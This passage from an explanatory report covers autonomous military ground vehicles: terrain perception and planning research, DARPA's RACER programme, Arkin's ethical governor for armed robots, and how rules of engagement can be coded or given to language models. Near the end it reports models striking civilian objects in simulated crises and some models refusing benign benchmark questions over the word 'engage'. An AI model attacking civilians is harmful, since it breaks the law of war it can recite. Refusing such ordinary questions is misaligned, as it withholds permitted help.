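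*TerrainNet* (Meng, Hatch and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Washington, describes a similar method. The researchers sort the laser points in each column by height, average the three lowest to get the ground, then look upward for a gap of more than a metre. Anything above the gap counts as overhanging. If a column has points at 0, 0.03, 0.06, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.6 m, the ground is at 0.03 m, a plant reaches 0.9 m, and a branch hangs at 2.6 m. The branch is in the way because the researchers set the vehicle's required clearance at 3 m.

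They used this slow but accurate method only to prepare examples for training a neural network. The trained network predicted the heights of the ground, plants and branches from camera images alone in about 30 milliseconds. A vehicle using it drove 1.1 km over snow-covered hills.

### From a map to a cost

The software then has to estimate traversability, meaning how safely and easily the vehicle can cross each patch of ground. It records these estimates in a cost map, a grid in which higher numbers mean worse ground.

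X-Racer calculates the cost of crossing each cell from slope, curvature, roughness, bumps, holes and the camera labels. Because these inputs are uncertain, it calculates a range of possible costs for each cell and uses the average of the worst ones (the conditional value at risk). For example, one cell might have a known cost of 0.3, while another has an 80% chance of a cost of 0.1 and a 20% chance of a cost of 1. The second cell has the lower average, 0.28, but the worst fifth of its possible costs average 1. A planner that compares overall averages will therefore cross the second cell, while one that compares the averages of the worst fifth will cross the first.

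The cost of crossing terrain also depends on speed. In *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation*, a kerb has a low cost at a crawl but a high cost at speed, while a tree has a high cost at any speed. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) points out that cost also depends on the vehicle and the operator's preferences, so there is no correct cost map to train software on. Researchers have instead used the jolts to a vehicle and the routes that human drivers choose.

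#### Learning from jolts

Stavens and Thrun had already trained software to predict jolts from Stanley's laser readings. *SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Mellon project with funding from the Army Research Laboratory, let a vehicle learn to make such predictions while driving. First, a passenger rated the ride over different kinds of ground, and the researchers tuned a formula to calculate matching roughness scores from motion sensor and suspension readings. The vehicle then recorded how each patch of ground under its tyres looked in the camera image, how fast it was driving and how rough the patch was. It used these examples to predict the roughness of similar-looking ground ahead and to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

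The user sets the highest acceptable roughness, and the software calculates a speed limit for each cell. It gradually raises the limits if the ride is smoother than expected and lowers them if the ride is too rough. In one example, the software at first overestimated how rough grass would be. After a few seconds of driving on grass, it could distinguish smooth grass from rougher vegetation.

A vehicle can learn in this way only about ground that it can survive driving on, which excludes obstacles such as trees. In *SALON*, a person therefore clicked on one tree in an image beforehand, and the software heavily penalized routes through anything that looked similar. It also treated anything very unlike its stored examples as impassable.

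Each driving method completed five laps of a course. The safety driver intervened 23 times with the method that judged terrain by its shape alone, and three or four times with *SALON*, depending on how much roughness *SALON* allowed. An earlier method, trained on far more data, needed four interventions and was usually faster, but it more often took a needlessly bad route.

#### Learning from human drivers

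The second approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a skilled driver has chosen a good path and looks for a cost map that would explain the choice. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026), a later project by Carnegie Mellon and the company Field AI, applied it to about four hours of driving. The software takes a 50 m stretch of a human drive and plans its own path to the same endpoint. It then lowers the cost of the cells that the human crossed and raises the cost of those that its own path crossed, so the changes cancel out where the two paths coincide. After many repetitions, the lowest-cost path resembles the human one.

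Learning from routes that people have driven can teach the software to avoid trees without hitting any, but a route gives little information about ground the driver never came near. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* reports that a map trained on routes alone was nearly uniform outside the corridor that people had driven.

### Guessing at ground not yet seen

At speed, much of the map is empty because bushes and hilltops block the view and few laser points land on distant ground. X-Racer fills the gaps by simple interpolation from nearby cells, which *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) criticises because camera images contain better evidence. X-Racer also takes about half a second to turn sensor readings into a cost map. At its top speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), the vehicle travels about 7.5 m in that time, which adds to its stopping distance.

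Frey and colleagues trained a neural network, *RoadRunner*, to address both problems. They recorded drives and combined the maps X-Racer made over 60 seconds, including those made after it got closer to each obstacle. A cactus that showed up as only a few laser points at 60 m would appear clearly in a later map. They used the later map as the correct answer for the earlier images, so the network could learn to recognise a cactus from far away without anyone labelling the maps by hand.

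*RoadRunner* cut the delay to 140 milliseconds, in which a vehicle at 15 m/s travels about 2 m. Compared with X-Racer, it also reduced error by 52% in the cost map and 36% in ground height. Frey and colleagues measured these errors against X-Racer's own later maps, not against an independent survey. If X-Racer misjudged something even at close range, such as a rock hidden by grass, the network would have learned the same mistake and the test would not have counted it as an error.

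*TravSUITE* also learns to fill in unseen ground from later views. Triest and colleagues tested it on a snowy course of about 1.4 km with vegetation and man-made obstacles:

| Software | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs, gaps not filled | 4 | 1 | 4.3 m/s |
| Gaps filled, hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.2 m/s |
| Gaps filled, learned costs | 2 | 2 | 4.8 m/s |
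| Gaps filled, learned costs, extra caution where uncertain | 1 | 0 | 4.5 m/s |

Without gap-filling, the software assigned a low cost to vegetation outside the cameras' view, and the vehicle drove into a dead end. The other versions estimated that the hidden ground was probably bad, so the vehicle took a longer path along the trail. Gap-filling appears to help, but the numbers are too small to rank the other three versions. The vehicle needed fewer interventions with the hand-designed formula than with the learned costs until the researchers added the extra caution.

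These maps reach only about 50 m from the vehicle. A planner that treats everything farther away as equally good may choose an easy path that leads to a cliff or a thicket. *Long Range Navigator (LRN)* (2025) describes a network that uses camera images to pick promising directions beyond the edge of the map, without mapping the distant ground. Adding it to existing driving software reduced interventions on a walking robot and on a large vehicle.

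### Planning by sampling

Both the University of Washington and JPL teams chose their paths with an algorithm called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). Many times a second, it goes through these steps:

1. Generate a large number of random variations on the current plan. Each one is a sequence of steering and speed commands for the next few seconds.
2. Predict the path that the vehicle would follow under each sequence.
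3. Add up the costs along each path, including the cost of the ground, the risk of rolling over and the remaining distance to the goal.
4. Give each sequence a weight proportional to exp(−cost/λ), so that cheap paths count for much more than expensive ones.
5. Average the sequences using these weights, send the first command to the vehicle, and start again.

The constant λ sets how strongly the algorithm favours the cheapest paths. Suppose λ = 2 and there are only three samples:

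| First steering command | Cost | exp(−cost/2) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° left | 10 | 0.00674 | 0.73 |
| 4° left | 12 | 0.00248 | 0.27 |
| 10° right | 20 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

The weights are the numbers in the third column divided by their sum, 0.00926. The steering command is the weighted average, 0.73 × 10° + 0.27 × 4° − 0.005 × 10°, or about 8.3° to the left. With λ = 10, the weights would be 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17, so the high-cost path would noticeably affect the steering, and the command would be only about 4.4° to the left.

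Averaging can fail when a tree stands straight ahead and the paths to its left and right are equally good, because their average leads into the tree. Sampling close to the previous plan reduces this risk, because once the vehicle has begun to turn left, most new samples also go left. Han and colleagues sampled from several distributions at once, including one for sudden braking, so that the planner could abandon a plan that had become bad. Random sampling can also make the commands jitter, as *Learning Terrain-Aware Kinodynamic Model for Autonomous Off-Road Rally Driving* (2023) notes.

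MPPI works with almost any cost function. Many other planning methods need a smooth one because they use its slope to improve a path. MPPI only has to calculate the cost of each sample, which a graphics processor can do for thousands of samples in parallel. Meng and colleagues used 3,000 samples per step. Han and colleagues' planner took about 30 milliseconds per step, and X-Racer's planned five seconds ahead.

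Han and colleagues used this freedom to add physics. A common rule for preventing rollovers forbids slopes above a fixed angle, but a vehicle can also roll over on a gentle slope if it turns too fast. They therefore penalised a path when

|v²κ − g sin φ| / cos φ

exceeded a limit. Here v is the speed, κ is one divided by the turning radius, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and φ is the angle at which the ground tilts the vehicle towards the inside of the turn. The researchers raised the limit until the safety driver found the driving too risky, and settled on 3.4 m/s².

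They tested the rule on circles of 15 m radius on a 10° hillside. Where the slope banks into the turn, a limit of 3.4 allows about 8.7 m/s. On the opposite side, where φ is −10°, it allows about 5 m/s. An expert driver also went fastest on the first side and slowest on the second, but was faster than the software throughout. The fixed-angle rule would have set no speed limit, because the hillside never exceeded its 20° threshold.

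A similar rule for ditches limited the force on the front wheels. The vehicle finished the 3 km course in 8 minutes 54 seconds with this rule, against 11 minutes 22 seconds with the simpler method, which slowed down fully for every ditch. But on the reversed 2 km course, the vehicle was 13 seconds slower with the new method and needed the intervention at the hilltop.

### What still goes wrong

Tall grass looks solid but a vehicle can usually drive through it, while a deep puddle looks flat and may not be safe. Software can learn from experience that grass is soft, but it then also rates grass that hides a rock as easy to cross. Lasers and cameras cannot reliably detect the rock, and the vehicle cannot use past jolts to predict whether this patch hides one. Slowing down in tall grass is the obvious precaution, but that works against RACER's goal of driving fast.

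Software also has trouble with obstacles in plain view. Meng and colleagues scored their network on each type of terrain by dividing the area where its labels matched the true labels by the total area that either set of labels covered, so a perfect score is 1. The best version scored 0.93 for grass but 0.51 for bushes, 0.28 for rocks and 0.19 for trees. Small objects can score low because of slight position errors, since placing a rock one 40 cm cell away from its true position can reduce its score to zero. But at high speed, an error of that size may determine whether a wheel hits the rock.

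None of their network's seven classes was water or mud. Adding these classes would help only partly, because a picture does not show how deep a puddle is or how firm the mud is below the surface. Jolts are also a poor guide, because a bog gives a smooth ride until the vehicle sinks. Software that learns only from roughness might therefore rate a bog as excellent ground. The difference between commanded and actual speed would be a better signal, because it grows when the wheels slip. Sivaprakasam and colleagues used this signal when they tested their method on recordings from a four-legged robot.

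On unfamiliar ground, a model may be wrong without any sign of error. Triest and colleagues tested this with traffic cones, which were not in their training data, by placing them on the trail. When costs were based on average predictions, the software planned a path straight through the cones. The cautious version gave the cones a higher cost because its predictions for them varied widely, and it went around them through the grass. This works only if the predictions vary for things the model was not trained on. If they consistently match a new object to a familiar harmless one, the added caution does not help.

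A vehicle that treats everything new as dangerous cannot enter new terrain. *TravSUITE* makes the vehicle more cautious when it is moving fast and lets it take more risk when it is making little progress. This can free a vehicle that has stopped in front of harmless weeds, but it could also send one into a real obstacle after a long enough wait.

### Adapting to new terrain in a day

In its closing account of RACER, DARPA describes fast adaptation as part of the programme's most significant accomplishment. According to Stuart Young, the programme's manager, retraining a model for a new environment used to take weeks and now takes a day. DARPA has not published how well a vehicle drives after retraining.

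The fourth experiment partly supports the claim. Two teams arrived in Texas without data from the area and completed more than 150 miles. But DARPA did not report how the vehicles performed on the first and last days, so it is unclear how much of this result came from retraining and how much from software that already worked fairly well on new ground.

Research outside the programme shows that some kinds of learning take far less than a day. *SALON* adjusted its roughness predictions in under a minute. Over five laps at its stricter roughness setting, interventions fell from two to one, then to none on the last three laps. At the looser setting, the counts were two, none, one, none and one. The quick learning depended on a vision model that other researchers had already trained on a huge number of images, and on a person who marked a tree as dangerous.

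*TravSUITE* needed only about four hours of human driving. Its predicted paths were about as close to human ones at a site it had not seen in training as at the site where it was trained. However, Triest and colleagues say they still need to test it in other kinds of landscape and on other vehicles. Han and colleagues say their planner can require significant tuning when the environment changes, separate from retraining the perception model.

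It is therefore plausible that a perception model can be updated in a day if the vehicle stays the same and the new terrain is similar to the old. No published evidence shows that a day of training makes driving in a new landscape as safe as in a familiar one. To test this, DARPA could have compared interventions per kilometre on arrival, after one day and after several weeks of training. The update also requires data from the new terrain, which a team at an American training area can collect in a morning of driving but an army about to enter enemy territory usually cannot.

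### What a battlefield adds

In October 2025, Army engineers used RACER's heavy vehicle in a mine-clearing demonstration at Fort Hood. The next month, soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise at Fort Irwin sent the light vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. Young suggested that such robots could replace human scouts who now go 12 or 15 km into enemy territory. DARPA has not published how far the vehicles went or whether the opposing side found them.

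A scout has to stay hidden, but RACER's vehicles use laser sensors, and Meng and colleagues warn that an observer can detect the light these emit. Their camera-only software avoids this problem, but cameras judge distance less accurately than lasers, especially far away and among plants. The cost map can also favour a smooth, firm trail along an exposed ridge over a slower but better hidden route through a wooded hollow. In the fourth experiment, DARPA began work on planning that accounts for tactics and asked soldiers at the base for advice, but it has not reported any results.

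Mines are a harder problem for software that learns from experience. A buried mine may not change the shape, colour or roughness of the ground enough for a camera or laser to detect it, and a vehicle cannot learn about mines by driving over them. Learning from human drivers may even increase the danger, because it teaches the software to prefer trails, where an enemy expects vehicles to pass. The planner would need information from other sources, such as engineers' reports or mine detectors, and could use it to mark areas to avoid on the map.

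Soldiers and civilians may also be lying in the grass. None of *TerrainNet*'s seven classes is a person, and it estimates the ground under vegetation so that a vehicle can drive through plants it cannot see through. A wounded soldier in tall grass is *hors de combat*, and software working as intended could drive the vehicle over that soldier. An army using such software would need a separate way to detect people, or a rule against driving through tall vegetation where people may be hiding.

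Driving without satellite signals also affects the use of weapons. Rules of engagement often permit attacks only within a stated area, and a robot whose position estimate has drifted by 200 m may be on the wrong side of the boundary. The drift hardly affects its ability to avoid rocks, so good driving doesn't show that the position estimate is accurate. The robot or its operator would have to check the position against a landmark or another independent source before using it for an attack.

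## The ethical governor: rules of engagement written as software

In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed writing the law of war and the rules of engagement into the software of armed robots. The US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier military grants. According to *Ethical Robots* in *Communications of the ACM*, he spent the first year surveying military people, roboticists and policymakers, the second designing the software, and the third building and testing a prototype.

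The main part of the design is a program Arkin called an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the robot's control program and its weapon. The control program can send a command to fire, but the weapon stays locked unless the shot complies with the governor's rules.

### Why a machine might be more lawful than a soldier

Arkin asks only that a robot break the law less often in battle than human soldiers do, and does not expect it to behave perfectly. Lin and colleagues adopted the same standard in their study for the US Navy.

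Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) gives six reasons why robots could meet this standard. A robot does not need to defend itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who is in front of it. It feels no fear or anger. Future sensors may detect more than human eyes can, and a computer can combine reports from many sources faster than a person. A robot could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress interpret new information as confirming what they already believe. Arkin notes that this may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot that reports what the soldiers around it do might deter them from committing crimes.

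Much of his evidence about human soldiers comes from a 2006 survey of American soldiers and Marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish its mission. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

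These answers support Arkin's view that human conduct leaves room for improvement, and the link with anger fits his explanation. But the figures do not measure unlawful killings or how often a robot would make mistakes. A robot without anger could still kill more civilians than an angry soldier if it were worse at recognising them.

Remote control also removes much of an operator's fear and leaves the decision to fire with a person, but Arkin is wary of it. He cites reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan, and writers who argue that killing from a distance makes it easier to forget that the victims are human.

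### From a proposed shot to permission

When the control program proposes an attack, the governor goes through these steps:

1. Turn data from the sensors, maps and mission orders into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is close to a hospital".
2. Retrieve the rules in force. The software stores the law of war separately from the rules of engagement for the mission, and changing the former requires permission from two people.
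3. Check the prohibitions. If the attack would break any of them, block it.
4. Check the obligations, which are orders to attack certain targets. If none applies, block the attack.
5. Look for a weapon and a firing position that would keep civilian harm to an acceptable level. If there is none, block the attack.

If F₁ to Fₙ are the conditions for the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₘ the conditions for the obligations, an attack gets past the fourth step only when this is true:

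NOT (F₁ OR F₂ OR … OR Fₙ) AND (O₁ OR O₂ OR … OR Oₘ)

Suppose the only obligation is to attack enemy convoys, and the only prohibition is against attacking near cultural landmarks. The governor allows an attack on a convoy in open country, but the prohibition makes it block an attack on a convoy beside a museum. Attacking a lone enemy soldier in open country breaks no prohibition, but the governor still blocks it because no one has ordered attacks on lone soldiers.

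Arkin chose a stricter default than the American standing rules of engagement, which generally permit what no superior has restricted. He wanted someone to write and accept a specific order for every kind of attack, to make clear who was responsible. But the design gives the robot no discretion to spare a lawful target. A soldier may let an enemy truck go, but the robot fires if the truck matches an obligation and passes the other checks, unless the operator stops it.

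The recognition software assigns each possible target a degree of certainty, and the governor compares this with a threshold that people set before the mission. The robot may not fire if the certainty is below the threshold, though it could move to get a better view.

The governor fails safely when it lacks evidence about the target, but not when it lacks evidence about protected people and places nearby. If the software does not recognise a tank, no obligation applies and the weapon stays locked. But if it does not detect a hospital, the condition for the prohibition is not met and the attack may go ahead.

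### Weighing civilian harm

For the fifth step, Arkin's team gave each target a level of military importance and used a table to set the most civilian harm the governor would accept:

| Importance of the target | Most civilian harm accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries different release positions, discards any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is too high for the target's importance, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon gives an acceptable option, it blocks the attack.

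Because the search stops at the first acceptable weapon, it may not find the one that would harm the fewest civilians. In the team's made-up figures, a 500-pound bomb was 90% effective against a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet (610 m) away. A Hellfire missile was 20% effective but endangered civilians only within 20 feet (6 m). If the harm from the bomb was acceptable, the governor would never evaluate the missile. A commander who must take all feasible precautions might at least have to ask whether several missiles would do.

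People make most of the judgement about whether civilian harm is excessive before the table is used, when they decide how important a target is and how many deaths count as "low". They may set a convoy's importance at 2 without knowing that it will be the only force blocking a brigade's retreat by the time the robot finds it.

### The simulated missions

In 2009 Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The control program tried to attack every enemy target it identified, so the governor had attacks to block.

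In one mission, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral, inside an area where it had permission to attack. The scenario was based on 2006 news reports that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack.

In the other mission, the drone found a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The governor rejected release positions from which the weapon would damage either building. It then found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

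These missions tested the logic but not target recognition, because the simulation had already identified the fighters, the hospital and the taxi. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate recognition was a major assumption of the research.

A ground robot would make the governor's task harder. The robot might not see a taxi behind a wall, and it could fire only from places it could reach, so a ditch might keep it from the safest firing position. The harm calculation would also change, because the team drew circles around the point where a bomb would land, but machine-gun bullets that miss their target endanger people far behind it.

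The Pentagon gave no sign of whether it would use the software. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," Arkin told Communications of the ACM. He told the robotics website Robohub that his group had since developed a version of the governor for health care.

### The responsibility advisor

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program called the responsibility advisor. Before a mission, the operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, which the program checks. The operator then chooses from a list of missions that a commander has approved. The program displays each obligation in plain language, followed by related cases from the news, and the operator must confirm each one. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.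 Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

The operator can also override the governor during a mission:

| Governor's decision | Does the operator override it? | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Locked |
| Do not fire | Yes | Unlocked |
| Fire | No | Unlocked |
| Fire | Yes | Locked |

Logicians call this relationship "exclusive or". It is dangerous because the same command can lock or unlock the weapon. If an operator tried to stop an attack just as the governor withdrew its permission, the command could unlock the weapon instead.

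The two-person rule for unlocking guards against this. Two authorised people must send separate coded messages, and the operator must first acknowledge every prohibition that the attack would break. The system then notifies legal counsel in the US military and international authorities. One operator can lock the weapon at once, without explanation. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wise to leave out the unlocking override, so that the system can err only on the side of not firing.

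The researchers tested the advisor by having an experimenter pose as an inexperienced user. One mission was the cemetery attack, and the other resembled a video in which an American helicopter crew shot three people planting a bomb and then, on instructions, killed the one who was only wounded. The program displayed the relevant rules both times. The researchers left it to later studies to test whether reading the rules would change an operator's behaviour. Operators who confirm the same screens before every mission might stop reading them. Governments at the UN are still debating whether a person can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

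### Three rules from a soldier's card

Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq* reproduces a laminated card that American soldiers and Marines received in 2003. The table paraphrases three of its rules and separates the conditions that software can test from those that need interpretation:

| Rule | What software can test | What needs interpretation |
|---|---|---|
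| On order, you may attack enemy military and paramilitary forces | Time: has the order come, and is it still in force? | Does this person belong to those forces? |
| Do not fire into populated areas or buildings unless the enemy is using them for military purposes or you must defend yourself; minimise collateral damage | Place: are the target's coordinates inside an area marked as populated? | Is the enemy using the building? Is someone showing hostile intent? How much civilian harm would be excessive? |
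| If you must fire on a bridge, dam or similar object to engage a hostile force, disable it rather than destroy it, if possible | Weapon: does the list of weapons for such objects include this one? | Is it necessary to fire? Would disabling the object be enough? |

A programmer could write the first part of the second rule as a prohibition that applies when this is true:

TargetInPopulatedArea AND NOT EnemyUsingBuilding AND NOT NeededForSelfDefence

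The first condition is the easiest to check, because the software only has to compare the target's coordinates with boundaries on a map. The result can still be wrong. A ground robot calculates a target's position from its own position and the direction and distance to the target. If the direction is off by one degree, a target 800 m away appears 14 m to one side, perhaps on the wrong side of a street. Any drift in the robot's estimate of its own position adds to the error. The map may also be out of date, for example if refugees have moved into an empty factory.

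The second condition depends on what people are doing inside a building and why. A rifle in a window, a radio aerial on the roof or a truck that stops there every night is evidence that the enemy is using the building, but each also has innocent explanations.

The third condition involves hostile intent. To make this testable, a programmer might treat a car as hostile if it is within 50 m and has not slowed after two warnings. A computer can measure both, but the rule would also treat a driver as hostile if their brakes had failed or they didn't understand the warnings, and it would miss an attacker who slows down to look harmless. A soldier can make the same mistakes, but can also notice that the driver is waving frantically and take that into account.

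Proportionality in self-defence is just as hard to code. Under the standing rules in the *Operational Law Handbook*, American troops may use more intense force than the attacker, but the nature, duration and scope of that force must not exceed what a decisive response requires. A program can count rounds or seconds of fire, but it also needs a way to judge when the threat has ended.

Rules about weapons are often easier to code, because the American system already lists many of them as numbered measures. Measures 001 to 099 cover actions that require the secretary of defense's approval, and measures 100 to 599 let commanders restrict the use of force. Software can check whether a measure is active and block the weapon accordingly.

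The governor also needs the current rules. The *Operational Law Handbook* warns that rules of engagement may change a great deal in the first days of an operation. It advises officers to print new cards in a different colour and destroy the old ones, or to date every card. A robot that lost its radio link before a change would still be working from the old rules. One solution is to make its permission to fire expire after a set time, but the weapon might then lock in the middle of a fight.

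Exceptions also make the rules harder to code. In the cemetery mission, the governor banned all attacks near cultural landmarks. The rules-of-engagement card for Iraq allowed troops to strike such sites in self-defence, so following it exactly would have required the governor to assess hostile intent there too. A flat ban is easier to program and protects the site, but it could leave soldiers without support if someone fired on them from the cemetery.

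### When most people in view are civilians

The card also requires "positive identification", which it defines as reasonable certainty that the target is a legitimate military one. The governor applies this rule by requiring the recognition software's certainty to exceed a threshold. But software that is reliable in one place can be dangerously unreliable in another.

Suppose a robot watches 1,000 people in a town, of whom 2 in 100 are combatants. Its software recognises 95% of the combatants and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. These are invented figures, but the calculation works for any recogniser:

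- There are 20 combatants, of whom it flags 19.
- There are 980 other people, of whom it flags 19.6 on average.
- In total it flags 38.6 people, of whom 19, or 49%, are combatants.

About half of the people it flags are therefore not combatants, although it makes a mistake about only 2% of such people. The reason is that there are 49 times as many of them. The result depends heavily on who is present:

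| Combatants among the people in view | Combatants among the people flagged |
|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 98% |
| 10 in 100 | 84% |
| 2 in 100 | 49% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 9% |

The first row shows how testing can mislead an army. If engineers test the software on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, 98% of its flags will be correct. If they then use 98% as the certainty of every flag and set the governor's threshold at 95%, the robot will treat every flag in the town as certain enough to fire on. For 95% of the flags in the town to be correct, the software's false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% of civilians to about 0.1%.

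If the software checked each flagged person again and its errors were independent, about 18 combatants and 0.4 other people would remain, so 98% of those flagged twice would be combatants. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a man carrying a long shovel may look like a man with a rifle in every image from the same angle. Moving the robot or using a different kind of sensor would help more than repeating the test.

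Keeping civilians away from the robot also helps. Arkin (2014), in *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, would limit such weapons to wars between states and specialised missions such as guarding a demilitarised zone, countering snipers and clearing rooms. He would exclude counterinsurgency and warn civilians beforehand, for example with leaflets. In a guarded zone that civilians rarely enter, combatants may make up a large share of the people in view. Room clearing is less promising because families often stay in their homes during a battle.

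### Sharkey's objections and Arkin's replies

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, was among the best-known critics of Arkin's project. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he argued for a ban on robots that choose human targets by themselves.

One of Sharkey's objections is that programmers have no usable definition of a civilian. *Additional Protocol I* defines civilians as people who are not combatants, which gives a computer nothing to look for. Sharkey also argued that sensors could tell that something was a person but little else, and that robots lacked the common sense to understand what people were doing. His example was the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that dives onto enemy radars. It can compare a radar signal with a database, but it cannot tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof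 of a school.

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm, and the American military already had software for this. But if 200 children are in a school near the target, such software may only reduce the number killed to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. The governor addresses the easy problem by searching for a release position, but people must already have solved the hard one to set the values in its table of acceptable harm.

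He also pointed out that the governor depended entirely on information from recognition systems that others had yet to build. It could not itself distinguish a baby from a wounded soldier or decide how the law applied to a new situation.

Sharkey also objected to Arkin's use of the word "guilt" for another part of the design, a number that rises when a human reports a violation. Once the number passes a limit, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and argued that calling it "guilt" could mislead lawmakers into thinking the machine understood what it had done. He quoted a warning from a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that treating robots as moral agents "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement and ensuring operational morality". Sharkey would rather spend the money on better training and supervision for soldiers.

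Arkin accepts several of these points. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he calls his research "baby-steps" and acknowledges that recognising lawful targets and people who are out of the fight remains a profound technical challenge. He also agrees that robots have no moral agency and that a human must always bear responsibility for their use. But he sees no fundamental scientific barrier to a robot that obeys the law better than people do, and he objects to banning the technology before researchers know whether it could save civilians. He therefore prefers a moratorium on deployment until these weapons can meet international standards.

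Sharkey's objection to sensors has weakened since 2012 as image recognition has improved, and Ukrainian units now use software to highlight enemy positions. Better cameras don't solve the problem of definition, because an armed man's legal status can depend on what he has been doing and why. Arkin's standard requires robots to behave more ethically than human soldiers, not perfectly, but testing it would require a fair comparison of the two in the same situations. In 2014 he still listed benchmarks and evaluation methods for ethical machines as an open research question.

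### Rules of engagement and language models

A programmer had to turn every rule in Arkin's governor into logic. Language models can take rules in ordinary English, so engineers can give a model a phrase such as "hostile intent" without defining it, though they then depend on the model's interpretation.

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes ten rules of engagement for a language model at a checkpoint. One prohibits lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and another requires defensive monitoring if the intent is ambiguous. Operators may not override the rules. A second language model checks the first model's decisions. The rules set a cautious default, but they do not specify what evidence would confirm hostile intent. If the two models were trained on similar text, they may misread a scene in the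 same way.

Another of the ten rules limits the system to observing and reporting when noncombatants are suspected to be present. At most checkpoints nearly every driver is a civilian, so a system that followed this rule strictly would almost never do more than observe and report. This would protect civilians from the system, but soldiers at the checkpoint could not count on it to stop an attacker.

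*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) stays closer to Arkin's approach. It proposes turning rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent into executable clauses that a legal officer reviews. For some kinds of attack, every officer named in a clause would have to approve. The plan also ties a weapon's legal review to a registered version of its software, so the weapon could lose its permission to operate after an unauthorised update. This would guard against new recognition software changing which people a robot treats as targets, which can happen even if the governor's rules stay the same. The proposal uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone as its example and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

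*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 language models know the rules, using 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three answers. The models did well on rules about identification and hostile intent, but worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. A few refused to answer some questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters.

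Knowing a rule is only part of applying it. In one question, an attack on an important target is likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Some questions do not concern the use of force, such as one about an officer's financial disclosure, and none requires a model to interpret a camera image. Language models helped write the questions, and people checked them.

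Models may also break rules that they can recite. GPT-4o scored 95% and Gemini 2.5 scored 94% on the multiple-choice test by Johns and colleagues. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had these two models and LLaMA 3.1 act as nations in 90 simulated crises, and all three attacked civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average expected harm to civilians per strike, on Drinkall's scale, rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 near the end.

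The two studies set very different tasks, so they do not measure the same ability. Drinkall's models made decisions for whole countries, not for a robot in a street, and he warns that the results do not predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Developers have since replaced these models with more capable ones. *WARBENCH* (2026) also tests commercial models in simulated military crises to look for weaknesses in how they handle international law.

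An army could combine the two approaches by letting a language model propose actions and placing a governor between it and the weapon. The governor could block any attack on a hospital or school on its list of protected sites, even if the model generated a persuasive argument for it. For a farmhouse that isn't on the list, the model or a human would still have to work out who was inside and whether an attack would be lawful.

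## Armed robots under remote control: the Uran-9 in Syria and the Droid TW 12.7 in Ukraine

Armies that have used armed ground robots in war have mostly left judgement to a human operator, who steers the vehicle and fires its weapon over a radio or satellite link. If the link fails, the operator can do neither. Russia's Uran-9 repeatedly lost its link in Syria, and a researcher at Russia's defence ministry concluded that the robot could not perform its tasks. In Ukraine in 2025, a smaller and cheaper robot, the Droid TW 12.7, held a crossroads for 45 days, according to the unit that operated it.

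### SWORDS in Iraq

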